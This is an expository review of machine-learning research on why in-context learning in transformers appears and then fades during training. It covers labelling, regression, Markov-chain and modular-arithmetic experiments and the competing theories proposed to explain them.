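Singh and colleagues chose the offset, the competition and the difference in speed in this simulation, so the fading it produces is not independent evidence for the theory. A slight, temporary worsening of CIWL is more persuasive. It appeared in the simulation just as ICL was nearly complete, and when the researchers went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL test, they found a similar setback there. They don't fully understand it, but suspect that the growth of ICL temporarily pushes CIWL back.

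The overall pattern held across most of twelve random starts, although in some the vectors never left the initial plateau. The model also has no drawings, attention or sequences, so the link between its vectors and the transformer's layers is an analogy. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead derived a small set of coordinates from the equations of attention-only transformers. Each coordinate stands for a simple operation in a particular part of the network, such as matching a token to itself or to the previous position. They proved that, for a broad class of tasks, a model whose starting weights can be described by these coordinates can still be described by them throughout training. They showed only by experiment that ordinary models move towards such weights.

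### Making in-context learning last

The four-vector model predicts that ICL should persist in a transformer if it solves the task as well as CIWL does. When Singh and colleagues set μ to zero, so that CIWL was no longer better in the end, the model learned ICL, the faster strategy, and kept it. In all twelve simulations with this setting, **d** went to zero instead of **a**.

Singh and colleagues looked for a reason why ICL might be slightly worse than CIWL on the ordinary data. CIWL compares the query with a label, which never changes for a given class. ICL compares the query with another drawing of the same character, which can be any of 20, some quite unlike the query. So they changed the training sequences to make the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings with one label, so the associations were as hard to learn as before.

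ICL then persisted in the small transformer. The Flip score rose to 1 and stayed there for the 20 million or so sequences shown, by which point CIWL had taken over in the ordinary run. This is good evidence for the theory because the researchers derived the data change from it and saw the predicted effect. Changing the data is also an alternative to weight penalties for keeping ICL, and it adds no extra term to the loss.

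The experiment gives less clear evidence about which part of the theory is right. An identical drawing makes ICL more accurate, which corresponds to a smaller μ, but it may also make ICL easier to learn. The ability that persists may also be narrower, because a model trained on identical drawings only needs to find an exact copy of the query, while the model in the ordinary task has to recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting.

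In experiments with four language models, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) also found that the similarity between context examples and the target affects which strategy a model learns. They wanted the models to store a task in their weights while remaining able to learn from new examples. Contexts that contrasted in similarity produced a stable mixture of in-context and in-weights learning, and kept the models from collapsing into just one of them or into blind copying. High similarity throughout may therefore not be the best way to get flexible learning from context, even if it makes copying last.

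Singh and colleagues repeated the matched-drawing experiment with the larger, 12-layer transformer from the 2023 study, this time making all three context drawings from the query's class identical to the query. ICL again reached a Flip score of 1 and showed no sign of declining. In the comparison run with ordinary data, ICL was declining but had not disappeared completely when training stopped at about 400 million sequences. That is about 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the length of most runs in the 2023 study, and too short to tell whether identical drawings prevent fading or only delay it.

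## Do general solutions also fade in regression and sequence prediction?

In regression and sequence prediction, a general solution can fade even while the model still makes full use of its context. Both competing solutions learn from the examples in the input, so both count as ICL, but some models lose the ability to solve tasks that were not in their training data as training continues. The labelling models of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, ended up ignoring which label went with which drawing.

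### Two ways to estimate a slope

In linear regression, the model is given pairs of numbers, *x* and *y*, and has to predict *y* for a new *x*. In the simplest version, *y* is a slope times *x*, plus random noise. Each slope is a task. The model isn't given the slope and has to infer it from the pairs in the context.

Suppose the training data contain only *M* different slopes. One way to estimate the slope is ridge regression, which treats any slope as possible but small ones as more likely than large ones. Its estimate is

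slope = (sum of *x* × *y*) / (sum of *x*² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Adding σ² to the bottom of the fraction pulls the estimate towards zero, and the pull is strongest when there are few examples.

The other way is the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator, which considers only the *M* training slopes. It gives each slope *t* a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples, then takes the weighted average of the slopes:

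weight of *t* = exp(−(sum of (*y* − *t* × *x*)²) / 2σ²), divided by the total for all *M* slopes

For example, suppose the training slopes are +1 and −1, σ² is 0.125, and the context contains one example, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.6. The prediction error on this example is 0.4 for the slope +1 and 1.6 for the slope −1. Before the division, their weights are about 0.53 and 0.00004, so dMMSE puts nearly all the weight on +1 and estimates a slope of 1.00. Ridge estimates 0.6 / 1.125, or about 0.53.

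If the example came from the training task with slope +1, dMMSE is almost exactly right and ridge is off by 0.47. If it came from a new task with slope 0.5, ridge is off by 0.03 and dMMSE by 0.50. More examples would not help dMMSE with the new task. After ten examples with *x* = 1 and an average *y* of 0.5, ridge estimates 0.49, while dMMSE still estimates 1.00 because 0.5 is not one of the training slopes.

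dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, so training favours it for any finite *M*. But its advantage shrinks as *M* grows, because the training slopes cover the possible slopes more densely.

### How many tasks are enough

In the main experiments on this question, *x* is a list of eight numbers and each task is a list of eight slopes. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and compared their predictions with those of ridge and dMMSE. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. Models trained on many more behaved like ridge and solved new tasks almost as well as possible, even though dMMSE would have given them a lower training loss.

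Raventós and colleagues then trained the models on more sequences from the same tasks. This made the models more like dMMSE when the number of tasks was below a certain point, which they call the task diversity threshold, and more like ridge when it was above. For a model with eight layers, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or from more training steps. For a smaller model with four layers, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096.

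Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold, but the models with a lower threshold performed worse. Similarly, a penalty on large weights made ICL last longer in the labelling task.

In the four-layer models, the general solution appeared and then faded when the number of tasks was well below the threshold. The models' predictions moved closer to those of ridge early in training, then away towards dMMSE. With more tasks, the predictions came closest to ridge later, at a step roughly proportional to *M*<sup>0.47</sup>, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the number of steps. Above 1,024 tasks, the models were still getting closer to ridge when training ended at 2 million steps.

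Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, call the same pattern "forgetting". They trained 12-layer models for 500,000 steps. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the models at first matched ridge and did as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, but then got worse on new tasks and finished between ridge and dMMSE. With 4,096 tasks or more, the models matched ridge at the end of training. Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting when they trained models on several families of functions and tested them on families they had never seen.

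### The detour through ridge

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, named the pattern "transient ridge" and examined how models reach their final solution. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and one more on an unlimited supply, with a new task for every sequence. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so all the models shared at least one task.

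The out-of-distribution loss, which here means the loss on new tasks, fell and then rose for the models with 16 to 128 training tasks.

| Training tasks (*M*) | Loss on new tasks during training | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | Dipped slightly, then rose | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Fell towards the level of ridge, then rose to that of dMMSE | dMMSE |
| 182 or 256 | Fell, then rose part of the way | Between the two |
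| 362 or more | Fell and stayed low | Ridge |

These models needed far fewer tasks to end at ridge than the models in the two earlier studies. The studies differ in architecture, training procedure and noise (the variance was 0.25 in the earlier two and 0.125 here), so the threshold can't be a fixed property of eight-dimensional regression. Close to the threshold, even the seed might affect which solution a run ends at.

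A low loss on new tasks suggests a ridge-like solution but does not show how the model got there. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared all the runs using a method called joint trajectory PCA. They recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences from the one task that every model had trained on. There are 16 predictions per sequence, so each checkpoint gives 8,192 numbers. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each checkpoint a point and each training run a path.

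Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points from all the runs vary the most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Plotting the paths along these two directions gives a flat map of how the models' behaviour changed. The researchers then marked ridge and dMMSE on the map. dMMSE has a different position for each *M* because the list of training tasks is different.

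The second direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although the PCA calculation included neither predictor. With few tasks, a model's path led directly to dMMSE. With more tasks, the path bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE, and above the threshold it led to ridge and stayed there. The sequences came from a familiar task, so the detour affected how the models handled their training data as well as new tasks.

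The flat map accounts for only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so two points that look close on it could be far apart in the full space. Carroll and colleagues also measured distances in the full set of predictions, which is a better test of how close a model came to ridge. Both methods compare outputs, so neither shows that the network calculates a ridge estimate internally.

In regression, the later solution is less general than the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues attribute this shift to a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training.

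### A threshold or a long wait

It is less certain that models above the threshold keep the general solution permanently. Raventós and colleagues trained their small models four times as long and found the threshold in the same place, so it is unlikely that the original runs were too short. But they acknowledge that the runs were finite and that the learning rate fell during training.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found evidence of a slow drift at high task diversity. In one experiment, each task is an urn with its own proportions of different kinds of ball. The model sees a series of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. It can estimate the proportions from these balls, or use them to infer which training urn they probably came from. As in regression, the second method does better on the training tasks and worse on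 new ones.

Even with many training urns, the models slowly moved towards the memorizing method. Wurgaft and colleagues contrast this with the claim that, at high task diversity, longer training only brings a model closer to the general solution. They also found that the time before the memorizing method took over grew faster than the number of tasks. If enough tasks make the two methods give nearly the same answers, the general solution could persist however long training lasted.

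Raventós and colleagues found slower growth, but the two results may not conflict because the studies timed different events. Raventós and colleagues recorded when a model came closest to ridge, which marks the start of the decline, while Wurgaft and colleagues recorded when a model was equally close to both solutions. These times could grow at different rates even in the same task.

Wurgaft and colleagues also reproduced the change from a general to a memorizing solution in regression and in a labelling task. They group dMMSE with IWL because both rely on what the model has stored about its training tasks. This grouping makes experiments easier to compare, but it can hide how much a model still uses its context, since dMMSE needs the examples and pure IWL does not.

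### When the temporary solution is the cruder one

In other experiments, the solution that disappears is worse at new tasks than the one that replaces it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers to predict Markov chains, which are sequences where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. For instance, A might be followed by B nine times out of ten, while B is followed by A or B equally often.

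Every training sequence came from a new, randomly chosen chain with two or three symbols, so memorizing chains would not help. The model could use unigram statistics (how often each symbol appears in the context) or bigram statistics (how often one symbol follows another).

The sequence A B A B A B A contains four As and three Bs, so a unigram solution gives A the higher probability of coming next. A bigram solution uses only the symbols that followed the earlier As, which were B all three times. The best estimate for chains of this kind adds one to the count for each possible next symbol, so the probability of B is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 per cent.

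The models started by giving all symbols the same probability and soon reached the unigram solution. Their loss then hardly changed for a long time before dropping sharply as they switched to bigrams. The final circuit is a version of the induction head. It attends to every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one, so the model can estimate probabilities instead of copying from a single match. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data never switched to bigrams.

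Both solutions apply to chains the model has never seen, but the bigram solution, which appears later, predicts them better. This experiment is therefore not a case of a general solution giving way to memorization, although Carroll and colleagues list it as one.

The unigram phase also seems unnecessary. Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains where symbol frequencies gave no useful information. These models learned the bigram solution faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This is fairly good evidence that the unigram solution, which models usually learn first, delays the bigram one. When each symbol depended on the previous two, the models went through four phases, from equal probabilities to unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams (groups of three symbols).

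### Four algorithms in succession

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues instead trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, which makes memorization possible. They used between 4 and 2,048 chains, usually with ten symbols each, and found that four algorithms could account for the models' behaviour.

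| Algorithm | What it takes from the context | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Frequencies of single symbols | From those frequencies alone |
| Bigram inference | How often one symbol follows another | From those counts alone |
| Unigram retrieval | Frequencies of single symbols | From a weighted average of the training chains, favouring those with similar frequencies |
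| Bigram retrieval | How often one symbol follows another | From a weighted average of the training chains, favouring those with similar transitions |

Retrieval corresponds to dMMSE, since both rely on a stored list of training tasks, and inference corresponds to ridge. Of the four, bigram inference does best on new chains and bigram retrieval does best on the training chains.

Park and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the algorithms. They checked whether the model used bigrams by shuffling the symbols in the context, which preserves symbol frequencies but destroys information about order. They checked for retrieval by giving the model a sequence from a new chain and comparing its predictions with the training chains and with an equal number of random chains. If the model uses retrieval, its predictions should be closer to the training chains.

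They also calculated which blend of the four algorithms best matched each checkpoint's predictions. With 64 training chains, unigram inference came first. Bigram inference then replaced it, which made the model better at predicting new chains. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly began to take over, which made those predictions worse. The improvement that Edelman and colleagues saw and the loss of generality seen in regression can therefore both occur in a single run.

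Much of this doesn't show up in the loss on training sequences, because each change either lowers that loss or leaves it almost the same. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped at about step 600 and then began to rise, while the error on the training chains did not rise.

The blends fitted the models' predictions almost perfectly, but four adjustable weights might fit well even if the algorithms were wrong. Park and colleagues ran a better test by calculating the weights from training chains only and then using them to predict the error on new chains, including its later rise. They also found that they could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from the model's MLP neurons after it had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using bigram inference. The neuron evidence is preliminary, but it supports the view that the model had stored the chains by the end.

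The order varied across conditions. With 128 chains and a different position encoding, for example, the model used unigram retrieval long before either bigram algorithm. With only two symbols, which leave much less to memorize about each chain, bigram inference almost never became the main algorithm, even with 2,048 chains.

A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, or 1,024, before bigram inference appeared. Park and colleagues suggest that a wider model can memorize the chains faster, which leaves less opportunity for the general solution. Width had the opposite effect in Singh and colleagues' labelling task, where wider models kept their ICL longer.

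### New sums and familiar ones

Generalization also faded in a model that learned arithmetic from examples. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used tasks of the form

*z* = *ax* + *by* (mod 29)

where "mod 29" means dividing by 29 and keeping the remainder. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, for instance, then *x* = 10 and *y* = 5 give 35, and the remainder is 6. The values of *a* and *b* define the task, so there are 29 × 29, or 841, possible tasks. The model sees up to 32 examples of *x*, *y* and *z*, but never *a* or *b*.

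A model can generalize in two ways here. It can answer for new values of *x* and *y* in a task it was trained on, which it can do by working out which memorized task fits the examples and applying it to the new numbers. It can also solve a task with new values of *a* and *b*, which requires a method that works for tasks it hasn't memorized.

In a six-layer transformer trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell during the 200,000 training steps, so the later solution was again less general. He and colleagues recommend early stopping for deeper models, so that training ends before the decline. With substantially more tasks, the general solution prevailed in the six-layer model.

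Transformers with four or two layers did not show the decline, but for different reasons. With 256 training tasks, the four-layer model kept a balance between memorization and generalization, while the two-layer model could not solve new tasks at the end of training. The two-layer result is therefore not evidence that a smaller network preserves the general solution.

He and colleagues suggest that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete in the six-layer model. They base this on how the model's loss and accuracy changed with the number of tasks and examples. They also looked inside trained networks, but mainly two-layer ones, where generalization does not decline. The evidence that generalization declines in the six-layer model is therefore stronger than the evidence for the proposed cause.

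The general solution can also arrive late in these arithmetic tasks. According to He and colleagues, a model first learns to solve its training tasks and, if there are enough different ones, later combines what it has learned into a general method. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of arithmetic to study grokking, the opposite of fading. So knowing that a model is learning modular arithmetic is not enough to predict whether the general solution will fade or arrive late.

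## Why would a solution appear if it is not going to last?

A theory of fading has to explain both why the temporary solution comes first and why it later fades. Explaining one can make the other harder to explain. If the later solution has a lower loss, it makes sense that training ends there, but then the model could have learned that solution directly. If the temporary solution comes first because it is simpler, it isn't clear why the model ever replaces it.

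Singh and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the two strategies share parts of the network, based on a small labelling model. Other theories are broader, and some do not involve circuits at all.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with a result from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to explanations and updates them as data come in. Here, each setting of the network's weights is an explanation, and after *n* examples, the settings that predicted them best are the most probable. The probability of a solution, such as ridge, is the total probability of all the settings close to it. A solution can therefore be probable because its loss is low or because many nearby settings work almost as well.

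The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the second property. It is low when the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss, so it is roughly a count of the parameters that a solution really needs. If a solution has loss ℓ and LLC λ, the total for its neighbourhood is approximately proportional to

e<sup>−*n*ℓ</sup> × *n*<sup>−λ</sup>

The first factor shrinks as prediction errors add up. The second shrinks because fewer of the nearby settings still fit the data well as *n* grows, and it shrinks faster when λ is large. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

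free energy ≈ *n*ℓ + λ log *n*

Subtracting the free energy of ridge from that of dMMSE gives the log-odds in favour of ridge:

log-odds for ridge ≈ (LLC of dMMSE − LLC of ridge) × log *n* − (loss of ridge − loss of dMMSE) × *n*

Suppose that ridge has the higher loss by 0.01 and dMMSE has the higher LLC by 20. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Examples (*n*) | Penalty for complexity (20 × log *n*) | Advantage in loss (0.01 × *n*) | Favoured solution |
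|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | Ridge |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | Ridge |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 230 | 1,000 | dMMSE |

According to the formula, ridge appears first because it is simpler. A more complex solution later replaces it because that solution's advantage in loss grows with every example, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

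It also suggests that with very few training tasks, the model should learn dMMSE directly, because dMMSE has only a short list to store and so should be simpler than ridge as well as more accurate. With more tasks, dMMSE becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the model should use ridge for longer before switching. Halving the loss gap in the example to 0.005 would move the switch from about 19,800 examples to about 42,600. With very many tasks, training should end before the switch.

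The experimental timing fits this. Performance on new tasks peaked at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, at step 9,200 with 64 and at step 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC of their trained models by randomly shifting the weights and measuring the average rise in loss. For models that ended at dMMSE, the LLC increased with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge at about the point where the detour began. This is good evidence for the theory, because the LLCs could easily have been in the wrong order.

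But the LLC stopped increasing above 32 tasks, when it should have kept growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only partly reached dMMSE. Some estimates for models with few tasks also had not settled by the end of sampling. The LLC can only be estimated for a solution that some model has reached, so there is no estimate for dMMSE with very many tasks.

The theory also fails to explain why fading stops. With 362 tasks or more, the models stayed at ridge for all 150,000 steps, although the formula predicts that dMMSE always wins eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider four reasons:

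- The network may be too small to represent dMMSE accurately for so many tasks. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds.
- The runs may have been too short. But with 362 tasks, performance on new tasks was best at step 28,300, long before the end.
- The network may lose its ability to change. In a similar model, many weights shrank to zero late in training.
- Ordinary training may not follow the Bayesian formula closely enough.

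They reach no conclusion. The last possibility affects the whole argument, because training changes a transformer's weights step by step and never involves comparing whole regions of possible weights. The formula can suggest which solution should come first, but it can't give the step at which a real model will switch.

### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a formula for the model's actual predictions. They treat the output of a transformer as an average of what a memorizing predictor and a general predictor would each give:

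output = *p* × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − *p*) × (general prediction)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>)

η = γ × *N*<sup>1−α</sup> × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

*N* is the number of training steps, and the loss gap is again the advantage of the memorizing predictor on the training tasks. The memorizing predictor gets about 5 per cent of the weight when η is −3, half when η is 0, and 95 per cent when η is 3. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, consistent with how a network's loss usually falls during training.

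Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to measure each predictor's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program for it. No general method can calculate that length, so they compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor must store its tasks, so its file grows with the number of tasks. They then used an exponent, β, to convert file sizes into penalties.

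The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then predicted the model's outputs for other amounts of training and other numbers of tasks. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the outputs. It did about as well in the urn task and slightly less well in labelling. The value of *p* also tracked how near each transformer was to the memorizing predictor, with correlations of at least 0.98, although the researchers had not fitted it to that measure.

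Setting η to zero gives the time at which the memorizing predictor takes over:

*N*\* = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio in the brackets would make the wait four times as long. The theory therefore predicted that the time to fading would grow faster than the number of tasks. The prediction was roughly right, but the runs with the longest waits switched later than expected.

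These results are strong evidence that the formula describes the behaviour well, but weaker evidence about its cause, because the formula assumes that networks are biased towards simple solutions. File size may also be a poor guide to what is hard for a transformer. The fitted penalty for complexity fell exponentially as the MLP became wider, so it depends on the network as well as on the predictor. Wider networks memorized more, although width had the opposite effect in Singh and colleagues' labelling task.

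### A fast circuit and a slow one

ICL might also come first simply because it is quicker to learn. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) developed this idea with a labelling task. Each item is a list of 63 random numbers with one of two labels. The context contains 100 labelled items, one of which is an exact copy of the query. The transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP. One attention layer is enough because each position holds an item together with its label.

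The model memorized the labels and never acquired ICL when the training data had far fewer than 10,000 items, but it acquired ICL when there were far more. Nguyen and Reddy concluded that the result depended on learning speed rather than capacity, because the MLP could memorize up to 50,000 items when they trained it alone.

To study the race, they built a simpler model in which the attention head does all the ICL, the MLP does all the IWL, and the model adds the two outputs. Two numbers describe the attention head. β sets how sharply it focuses on the matching item, and *w* sets how much the label it finds there counts. Early in training, they change at the rates

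d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) × (e<sup>β</sup> − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) × *w*e<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is now the number of labelled items in the context and *c*₂ is between 0 and 1. Both numbers start near zero, so at first little happens. But each speeds up the growth of the other, and ICL appears abruptly after a long plateau.

The factor *c*₁ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes, which slows the learning of ICL. If the MLP finishes memorizing first, no error remains to drive ICL, and ICL never appears. Memorization time grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so memorizing twice as many items takes about 60 per cent longer. With enough items, memorization takes long enough for ICL to appear first.

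Nguyen and Reddy tested this part of the theory by predicting how the number of items needed for ICL would rise with the length of the context. Using the exponent 0.7 from separate experiments on the MLP, they predicted a power of 1.43. They measured 1.41 in the original transformer.

Once the model has ICL, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ *c*₃e<sup>−*w*</sup> + λ*w*²/2

Here *c*₃ falls as the MLP memorizes, and λ (not the LLC) is the strength of a penalty on *w*. Without the penalty, *w* keeps growing and ICL stays. With the penalty, the best value of *w* satisfies *w*e<sup>*w*</sup> = *c*₃/λ. If λ is 0.001, the best *w* is about 5.2 when *c*₃ is 1, about 0.57 when *c*₃ is 0.001, and only 0.01 when *c*₃ is 0.00001. The attention head fades as the MLP makes it unnecessary. The fading is slow because ICL has already removed most of the error that the MLP would learn from. At a *w* of 5.2,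 memorization is nearly 200 times slower than without ICL.

In the theory, ICL appears first because it is learned faster, but it fades only if a penalty is added. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the fading in the original transformer as well, by penalizing the attention parameters more heavily than the MLP parameters.

This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' 2023 finding that a penalty on all the weights preserves ICL, if the outcome depends on which strategy the penalty hurts more. A penalty on attention hurts ICL more, while a penalty on all the weights should preserve ICL if, as Singh and colleagues inferred, ICL needs smaller weights than IWL.

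Nguyen and Reddy's simple model conflicts more seriously with results from models trained without a penalty. ICL faded in the main experiments of 2023, and ridge faded in Carroll and colleagues' regression runs, but under the simple model the earlier solution would have persisted in both cases.

The difference probably arises because the matching item in their task is an exact copy of the query, so ICL has no disadvantage in accuracy. When Singh and colleagues (2025) made the matching drawings identical, ICL persisted in their models too. Either a penalty on attention or a difference in accuracy can therefore make ICL the worse option in the long run.

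### Accuracy that depends on the amount of data

A strategy's accuracy can also change as the model sees more data. This is the central idea of Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. (The first author is Bryan Chan, while Stephanie Chan led the 2022 study of bursty data.) Their model has three parts. An in-weight predictor uses only the query, and an in-context predictor takes an average of the context labels, giving more weight to items similar to the query. A gate then chooses between them or mixes them:

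output = α × (in-weight prediction) + (1 − α) × (in-context prediction)

The gate, α, can have a different value between 0 and 1 for every input.

The in-weight predictor needs repeated examples of a class. If there are *C* possible labels and the model has seen a class *n* times, the best in-weight predictor still has an extra loss of about

((*C* − 1) / 2) × (log *n*) / *n*

compared with one that knows the true label probabilities. With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after 10 examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000.

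The in-context predictor does not need to have seen the class before, but it can only favour similar items up to a point. Wrong labels in the context therefore always have some influence, which limits its accuracy. With the settings that Bryan Chan and colleagues use for illustration, and with three of eight context labels correct as in the 2023 handwriting task, its loss can't go below about 0.19. If each class has a definite label, the in-weight predictor would become better after slightly more than 100 examples of the class. ICL therefore appears first, while the model has seen too few examples of each class to memorize its label, and fades as examples accumulate.

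A model in training has no access to its future errors, so it is not obvious that it could learn to set the gate correctly. Bryan Chan and colleagues address this with a proof about regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret grows as the square root of the number of examples, it might be 100 after 10,000 examples (0.01 per example) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per example). The average loss then approaches that of the best fixed choice. This works because the model predicts each example before learning from it, so each new example also tests how well the model predicts data it hasn't yet learned from.

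The proof covers common training methods, but its guarantee weakens as the number of distinct inputs grows. In the handwriting experiments, whole sequences almost never repeat, so a real transformer would have to apply what it learned on one sequence to similar ones, and the proof does not show that it can.

In a synthetic task with common and rare classes, transformers lost ICL as the training set grew, and they lost it sooner for the common classes. When the inputs were noisier and therefore harder to memorize, ICL did not fade. Both results fit the theory. With very noisy handwriting, however, the transformer lost ICL even though a model trained only for IWL never did better than one trained only for ICL.

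The theory also doesn't predict what happens in cases like the 2023 study, where either strategy can solve the whole task. When Bryan Chan and colleagues trained on this kind of data for millions of steps, ICL persisted in the synthetic task and partly declined in the handwriting task. Their theory could explain either result, depending on which strategy is slightly better at the end, but they had no reliable way to measure that.

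They also tested Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset) to memorize where eight people live, using four real and four invented pairs of names and cities. Then they told the model in the prompt that each person lived in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where the person lived. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered Kjheergg. Afterwards it gave the memorized city for two of the eight people, Kjheergg for four, and a different invented name for the other two.

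So memorized facts can override the context in a language model. But the fine-tuning questions contained no useful context, so fine-tuning rewarded memorizing directly, and there were only eight cases. The test also does not show ICL rising and falling within one training run, so it does little to explain why ICL would come first.

### Fading without circuits

The theories so far all describe two competing solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue instead that the general solution in regression is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They used kernel regression, which learns only how much weight to give each of a fixed set of input features, so it can't develop new features or circuits during training.

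The argument is easiest to see in the earlier example with two training slopes, +1 and −1. The dMMSE formula then simplifies to

slope = tanh(*S* / σ²)

where *S* is the sum of *x* × *y* over the examples and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a model can so far learn only a straight-line function of *S*. The best it can do is to draw a straight line through the curve, which makes its estimate proportional to *S*. Ridge regression divides *S* by the sum of *x*² plus σ², and in long contexts this divisor changes little from one context to the next. The straight line is therefore close to ridge. As the model learns the bends in the curve, its estimates move towards −1 and +1, and it gets worse at other slopes.

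With more tasks and dimensions, the memorizing solution is a sum of many terms of increasing degree. A term's degree is how many input numbers it multiplies together. Turnbull and Simon calculated that kernel regression learns these terms roughly in order of degree. It first learns to predict from the average training task. It then learns the third-degree terms, which multiply an *x*, its *y* and the query's *x*, and its predictions come close to those of ridge regression. It eventually reaches the memorizing solution as it learns the higher-degree terms.

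The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks, such as kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. A model that hasn't learned these details uses only the average and spread of the tasks. It treats the tasks as if they came from a normal distribution, for which ridge regression is the best method.

This explains why the general solution appears and is then lost, and Turnbull and Simon did not have to fit any curves to training runs. With 16 tasks, their calculations matched kernel regression up to 50,000 examples, the most they could test. Memorization would come later than that, so they also trained random-feature networks, whose features stay almost fixed. Error on new tasks fell as the networks learned the third-degree terms, at around 100,000 to a million examples, and began to rise after about 10 million.

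They also tested this directly on 12-layer transformers. They trained each model on 256 tasks with the same average and spread, but varied the kurtosis, measured relative to a normal distribution. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer approached ridge and then memorized. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 per cent of its original value delayed memorization, and reducing it to zero kept the transformer close to ridge for the whole run. Because the number of tasks stayed the same, this is good evidence that the number alone does not determine when the general solution fades.

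The results rule out the idea that fading always requires competing circuits. They also challenge the idea that ridge and dMMSE are two separate solutions where training can settle, since kernel regression has only one best solution and passes near ridge on the way to it. But Turnbull and Simon studied only linear regression. In the labelling task, Singh and colleagues changed particular attention heads and observed the effect on ICL, so circuits could still be the cause there. The results are also compatible with the idea that simpler solutions come first, with the low-degree terms being the simpler part.

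### Where the predictions differ

Blocking ICL is one way to distinguish the theories. Under Nguyen and Reddy's theory, memorization should then go much faster, because ICL would no longer remove the error that drives it. When Singh and colleagues blocked ICL in their two-layer model in 2025, the later strategy developed at about the same time as it did without the block. This is evidence that ICL does not greatly slow the later strategy in that model, although losing the parts that the two strategies share might have cancelled out a gain in speed. Blocking ICL in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer would be a cleaner test.

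Another difference is whether a model switches for all inputs at once. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has a single *p* for the whole model at a given point in training. With Bryan Chan and colleagues' gate, a model can rely on memory for common classes while still using the context for rare ones, and in their experiments models switched first for common classes. To match this result, the formula would need a separate *p* for each class.

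The kurtosis experiment could also help distinguish between the theories. A list of 256 tasks takes up about the same space whatever its kurtosis, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts similar switching times unless the loss gap also changes. Calculating that gap for Turnbull and Simon's task sets would show whether the formula can account for the delay.

Researchers could also test the formula by fitting it to runs with fewer tasks, predicting when a model trained on 362 tasks should leave ridge, and training that model well past that point. The same experiment would be a weaker test of Carroll and colleagues' theory. A switch would support the theory, but a model that stayed at ridge would not refute it, because the theory does not predict when the switch should happen.

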